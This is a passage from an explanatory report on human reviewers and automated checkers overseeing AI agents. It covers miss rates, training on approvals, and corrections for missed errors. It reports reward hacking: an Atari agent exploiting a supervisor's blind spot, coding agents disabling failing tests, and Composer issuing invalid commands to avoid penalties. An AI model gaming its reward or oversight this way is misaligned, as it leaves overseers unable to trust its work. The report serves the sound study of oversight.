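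*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites several studies in which people's over-reliance on a program's advice depended on what they had been told about the program and how it presented its results. A company should at least tell reviewers which kinds of error its filter tends to miss.

Random checks of unflagged commands will rarely find those errors. In the example, a sample of 500 would contain one about half the time. The company could instead take errors that the filter is known to miss and plant them among the unflagged commands. This would measure the catch rate there and give reviewers a reason to keep looking.

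The catch rate also depends on who makes the final decision on flagged commands. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked. If a company had sent those 937 to the testers and they had decided the same way, only 13% of all the dangerous commands would have stayed blocked. A warning from the classifier would probably have made the testers more careful. Even so, a classifier this much better than its reviewers should block dangerous commands by default, and releasing one should require more than a single click.

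### Matching the remedy to the cause

A company can use the checks from the previous sections to find out why its reviewers miss errors, then choose a remedy from the table. Planting varied errors and giving reviewers feedback on them is a sensible first step, because the company needs planted errors to measure the catch rate anyway.

| Cause of misses | Remedy that acts on it | Evidence | Main cost or limit |
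|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers demand too much evidence | Bursts of common errors with feedback; honest reports of missed plants | Wolfe, for bursts; false feedback had a similar effect | More false alarms |
| Reviewers stop looking too early | Explaining what a missed error can do | Volunteers who read the emotional text took longer before answering "no cancer" | More time per review; may wear off |
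| Reviewers never look at the error | Planted errors of the same type | Becker and colleagues | No benefit for types that nobody plants |
| Reviewers approve too hastily | A few seconds to withdraw an approval | Fleck and Mitroff | No help with errors that reviewers fail to recognise |
| Reviewers' minds wander | Planted errors scattered through the shift | Indirect: airport screeners found the work more engaging | Nobody has tested it against mind wandering |
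| Careful checking doesn't pay | Bonuses for caught plants, fines for stopping harmless ones | Yin and colleagues, in theory | Reviewers must not be able to recognise the plants |
| Errors are too rare in what reviewers see | A filter that passes on suspicious commands | Kunar and colleagues, for computer-aided detection | People miss more of the errors that the filter misses |
| Reviewers can't recognise the error | A second reviewer with different expertise | Mixed results for double reading | Up to twice the labour |

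## Training an agent on approvals without treating silence as proof

No remedy catches every error, so an agent that learns from its reviewers will train on some mistaken approvals. How much harm these approvals do depends on what the training method assumes about an action that nobody stopped.

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues assumed that an action was safe if their human supervisor did not block it. They trained a program called the "Blocker" to imitate the supervisor, using a record of every proposed action, labelled as blocked or not blocked.

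In the game Road Runner, the Blocker had to stop the agent from dying on the first level. An early version worked until the agent had played about 16 million frames, when deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent had found a corner of the screen where the Blocker did not detect the danger, and dying there let it replay a level on which it scored well. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate 20-fold. They had been testing the Blocker on a held-out part of the human's labels. Such a test can't reveal a danger that the human consistently missed, because a Blocker that also misses it still matches the labels.

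They also worked out the cost of the labels:

labelling time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations. If it had been that good from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. If the person had also missed 30% of the catastrophes, it would have taken almost 160 days.

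### What newer methods assume about silence

*MILE* infers the most from silence, treating a decision not to step in as evidence that the robot's action was good enough, after allowing for the effort of stepping in. Its model of the supervisor doesn't include failing to notice an error, so it treats a missed error as an action almost as good as the person's own. The simulated supervisors in its tests followed the same model, so those tests could not show how much real misses would matter. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) rejects this family of methods for ordinary cars because they work well only with consistent interventions, and average drivers don't intervene consistently.

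*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a way to learn more from each intervention. The method predicts the steps the agent would have taken next and applies the person's correction to those too, assuming the person would have intervened in the same way there. This helps when interventions are rare, but if the person misses an error, there is no correction to extend.

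A lack of interventions doesn't prove that an agent is doing its task, even when the supervisor misses nothing. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated spacecraft whose supervisor stops it only if it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained with RLIF, which penalises only interventions, learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. The paper's method gives a reward of −1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, but also penalises the agent for departing from an earlier policy that encodes some knowledge of the task. If reviewers miss an error in that policy, this reward won't remove it.

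*Q-OIL* gives a bonus for the person's corrective actions and nothing for silence. A separate task reward determines whether the rest of the agent's behaviour was good. The method also keeps the bonus from spreading back to the moments before a takeover, because otherwise the agent would learn to make the mistakes that lead to one. The method doesn't rely on approvals, but it needs a trustworthy task reward. "All tests pass" is not a trustworthy reward for a coding agent, because the agent can also satisfy it by disabling a failing test.

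*UniIntervene++* uses a second learned agent to decide when to intervene and keeps the human as a backup. The human would then see even fewer errors, and people search worst when errors are rare.

### Labels from people who see few targets

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied how the low-prevalence effect carries over from individual judgments to the models trained on them. Participants judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed a blast, a cancerous cell.

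They first reanalysed two laboratory experiments with 96 students, who knew the prevalence in each block and got no feedback during the main part. At 10% prevalence, individuals missed 51.1% of blasts on average. Taking the majority verdict of several students raised the miss rate, and it rose further with each increase in the number of votes, up to seven. If voters are independent and each misses 51.1%, a majority of three misses 51.6% and a majority of seven about 52.4%. Voting reduces misses only when individuals miss fewer than half, as they did at 25% prevalence. A company that wants a second reviewer to raise the catch rate should therefore let either reviewer stop a command rather than require a majority to object.

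The field experiment involved 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the pictures each person saw had known answers, and people received feedback and credit towards prizes only for these. Epping and colleagues varied whether 20% or 50% of the known pictures showed a blast, and whether people gave a yes-or-no answer or used a slider to give a probability. In every group, 20% of the other, unlabelled pictures showed a blast.

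When 20% of the known pictures showed a blast, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of blasts in the unlabelled pictures and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the rest. Balanced feedback reduced misses and increased false alarms, much as the bursts of common targets did in the luggage experiments. But it also raised the share of blasts among all the pictures people saw from 20% to 30%, so the feedback itself may not explain the whole change.

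Epping and colleagues then combined nine judgments of each picture. With 20% feedback, the combined yes-or-no answers missed 28% of blasts. Averaged probabilities missed considerably fewer, since an answer of "40%" preserves a doubt that "no" throws away. They also recalibrated the probabilities with this formula, in which q is the stated probability and q′ the corrected one:

ln(q′/(1 − q′)) = α ln(q/(1 − q)) + β

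They chose α and β to fit the pictures with known answers. Correcting each person's answers separately raised individual miss rates to almost 60%, perhaps because each person had seen too few known pictures for a stable fit. Averaging those corrected answers and then recalibrating the averages gave about 9% misses and 3% false alarms. Before recalibration, the averages were far too low. About three quarters of the pictures that the group rated between 29% and 43% likely to show a blast did show one.

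Finally, they trained image-recognition networks on each set of labels and tested them against the true answers on new pictures. The network trained on labels that missed 28% of blasts missed 24% of them, so it inherited most of the bias. It may have done slightly better than its labels because labellers judged similar pictures inconsistently and the network averaged their judgments. Among the networks trained with 20% feedback, those trained on the recalibrated group labels missed the fewest blasts.

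A company could copy this by asking several reviewers how likely a command is to be an error and recalibrating their average on planted commands. If half of the planted commands are errors, an average rating that is corrected to 50% on that set would mean about a 1% chance of error in work where one command in 100 is an error. Epping and colleagues recommend using one set of items for feedback, which can be balanced, and a separate set for measurement, with the same prevalence of errors as ordinary work.

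The experiments tested only one task, and its targets were much more common than a good agent's errors would be. The networks also did not affect which pictures the labellers saw next, whereas an agent in training keeps changing the actions its reviewers see.

### How training itself can raise the miss rate

The numbers in the next two examples are invented to illustrate how this could happen.

Suppose an agent makes obvious errors, which reviewers miss 10% of the time, and subtle errors, which they miss 80% of the time. Each kind starts at 5% of actions. Each round of training reduces each kind by the share that reviewers catch, so obvious errors fall by 90% and subtle ones by 20%.

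| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | All errors | Overall miss rate | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 10% | 45% | 5.5% |
| After one round | 0.5% | 4% | 4.5% | 72% | 1.25% |
| After two rounds | 0.05% | 3.2% | 3.25% | 79% | 0.7% |

The reviewers' skill does not change, but their overall miss rate rises because training removes the errors they can see. The reported error rate falls eightfold while the true rate falls only threefold. Planted errors would not reveal the rise in the miss rate if the company kept planting equal numbers of each kind, since the measured rate would stay at 45%. The company would have to measure the miss rate for each kind separately and weight the results by how common each kind has become.

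Automated checkers show a similar effect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that one AI verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. The stronger model's mistakes were presumably harder to recognise, since the comparison took place outside training and software doesn't tire or get used to errors being rare.

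Errors may also stop shrinking because they pay. Suppose an error that the reviewer catches costs the agent P points of reward, while one that gets through gains it G points, perhaps because disabling a test finishes the task sooner. An error then brings mG − (1 − m)P on average, which is positive when:

m > P / (P + G)

With P = 4 and G = 5, training rewards errors on average once reviewers miss more than 44% of them. If we extend the line from the luggage experiment, reviewers reach that miss rate when one action in 1,000 is an error. Training would reduce errors while they were more common than that, because reviewers would catch enough of them, but would increase them again if they became rarer. The error rate would therefore settle near 0.1% instead of falling to zero.

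A larger penalty lowers the share of errors that reviewers must catch to deter them. If reviewers miss 86.4% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, the penalty for a caught error must be more than 6.4 times the gain from a missed one. But a low, steady error rate doesn't prove that the agent gains from its errors. The Pong agent that Saunders and colleagues trained kept attempting about one catastrophe per 100 episodes, although every attempt brought a penalty. The rate dropped when they switched learning off, which suggests that the agent was forgetting what it had learned.

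Errors pay in this example only because they bring a gain of their own. If approval is the only reward, acceptable actions earn it with probability 1 − f and errors with probability m. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show in a simplified model of training that the outcome depends on the difference:

J = 1 − m − f

When J is positive, errors die out, though more slowly the closer J is to zero. When J is zero, the agent learns nothing, and when it is negative, errors come to dominate. In experiments with a code-writing model, the direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted. Anthropic's testers would have a J of about 0.11 if they rejected 3% of routine commands, so training on their approvals would still reduce an agent's errors, but slowly.

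This result assumes that misses are random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) warns that J can't predict the outcome when a checker makes systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a checker wrongly approved answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. A type of error that reviewers always miss may therefore be more dangerous than several types that they sometimes miss.

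Leaving doubtful cases out of training can create the same kind of loophole. The company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on how users respond to its work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since these never brought a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was never penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor began counting invalid commands as failures and changed the reward for edits. It noticed the decline in edits by monitoring how often Composer made them, and a company could monitor unreviewed or unscored actions in the same way.

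### Treating approvals as unlabelled

A company can treat approved actions as a mixture of acceptable actions and missed errors, instead of labelling them all acceptable. This is positive-unlabelled learning, in which one class has confirmed examples (here, errors that a reviewer caught and a manager rechecked) and all other cases are unlabelled. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) explains that counting every unlabelled case as the opposite class introduces a systematic bias.

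Suppose the company is training a classifier to recognise errors. Training reduces a "loss", which measures how far the classifier's answers are from the right ones. The company needs the loss on acceptable actions, but it can't pick those actions out of the approvals. If π is the share of approvals that hide an error, and L is the average loss when the right answer is taken to be "acceptable", then:

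L(approvals) = (1 − π) L(acceptable) + π L(errors)

Rearranging gives the missing part, as *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) shows for chatbot preferences:

(1 − π) L(acceptable) = L(approvals) − π L(errors)

The company estimates L(errors) from the errors its reviewers caught and calculates π using Bayes' rule, which requires the miss rate. In the late stage of the coding example, reviewers caught 7 errors and missed 3. If the company still used the middle-stage miss rate of 16%, it would allow for only 1.3 missed errors, and the classifier would still be trained to treat more than half of the 3 missed errors as acceptable.

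The method also assumes that missed errors resemble caught ones. If reviewers catch disabled tests and miss exposed passwords, the subtraction corrects for additional disabled tests instead of the exposed passwords. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem with chatbot users who copy answers they like. A user who doesn't copy an answer may dislike it, or may seldom copy anything. The paper's method estimates the probability that the user likes an answer and the probability that the user would copy it if they did. For a reviewer, these would be the probability that a command is an error and the probability that the reviewer would object if it were.

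Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are right, and they tested it on simulated feedback. But those probabilities are hard to estimate from an approval log. If reviewers never stop a certain type of command, either the commands are harmless or the reviewers miss every bad one. Planting errors of that type would show which explanation is correct.

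### Correcting the reward for missed errors

If a manager rechecks every intervention, the only wrong labels left are approvals of errors. Statisticians call this one-sided label noise, and a company that knows the miss rate can correct for it on average.

Suppose an approval earns the agent 1 and a stop earns 0. An error then earns m on average, when it should earn nothing. Changing the reward for a stop to −m/(1 − m) fixes this:

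m × 1 + (1 − m) × (−m/(1 − m)) = 0

Reviewers miss 10% of the obvious errors in the earlier example, so a stop for one of these should earn about −0.11. They miss 80% of the subtle ones, so a stop for one of those should earn −4, because four get through for each one caught. The company therefore needs a separate miss rate for each type of error. If approvals are the only reward, using one rate for all errors makes the signal stronger without changing which actions it favours.

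A company that measured a miss rate of 16% would set the reward for a stop at −0.19. If the miss rate then rose to 30%, the agent would earn an average of about 0.17 per error instead of zero. Very high miss rates make training erratic because the few interventions carry huge penalties.

Researchers have mostly tested such corrections on automated checkers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that the corrections rest on two strong assumptions, that mistakes are independent and that their rates can be estimated accurately. According to Gupta and Joshi, corrections improved results by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points with real checkers in one study. In another, a correction failed even with the true error rates, because the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes. Corrections could fail for the same reason when reviewers miss an agent's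 subtle errors.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the error rates from a small set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. That may suit software, but people miss fewer errors when half of what they see is wrong than when errors are rare. A company that measured its reviewers this way would underestimate their miss rate at work and correct for it too little.

### Weighting approvals by review effort

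An approval after careful checking is better evidence than a reflexive click, so a company could give it more weight in training. If the weights followed the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, which fell during a session, an early approval would count more than three times as much as a late one.

A user's effort is hard to judge from a log. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed AI users who described long exchanges in which they typed little more than "yes", "no" or a request to fix something, without thinking about the content. Someone who does nothing for two minutes may be reading closely or may have left the room. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), which studied mouse and eye movements as feedback for language models, found that behaviour varied greatly between users and depended strongly on the length of the response.

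Weighting approvals by review time also requires an estimate of how the miss rate varies with effort, which can come from comparing how often reviewers catch planted errors in quick and slow reviews. The weights go out of date when reviewers become faster through practice, or when they find out that time counts and leave the review window open. If misses rise equally in quick and slow reviews, the relative weights may not change, and the training data will get worse without any sign of it. Weighting also leaves missed errors labelled as acceptable, even in the most careful reviews.

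### Keeping an audited set for evaluation

Whatever data a company uses to train the agent, it can keep a random sample of approved actions out of training and have specialists check each one thoroughly, with access to the backups, requirements and test results that the original reviewer may not have opened. It can then compare new versions of the agent by the errors specialists find in such samples rather than by how often reviewers object.

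Auditing approvals doesn't require knowing the reviewers' miss rate, so it still works when that rate drifts. But the result depends on the auditors' own miss rate, and if that rises unnoticed, the agent will look safer than it is. Auditing also takes a lot of work. In the late stage of the coding example, about 3 in 1,000 approvals contain a missed error. An audit of 1,000 approvals that found three would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.06% to 0.9%.

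Each new version of the agent needs a new sample, because old actions show only the errors that the old version made. Gupta and Joshi similarly recommend measuring a checker's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and recording a trusted score alongside the one used for training.

The audited actions have the company's best labels, so it may want to train on them too. It should use a separate batch for that, or the agent's score will partly reflect what it has already learned from the test. Occasional trusted labels may not be enough to protect training. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, using a perfect checker at every tenth training step meant that training was delayed rather than permanently stalled. Preventing a complete collapse required one at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the feature that fooled the ordinary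 checker.
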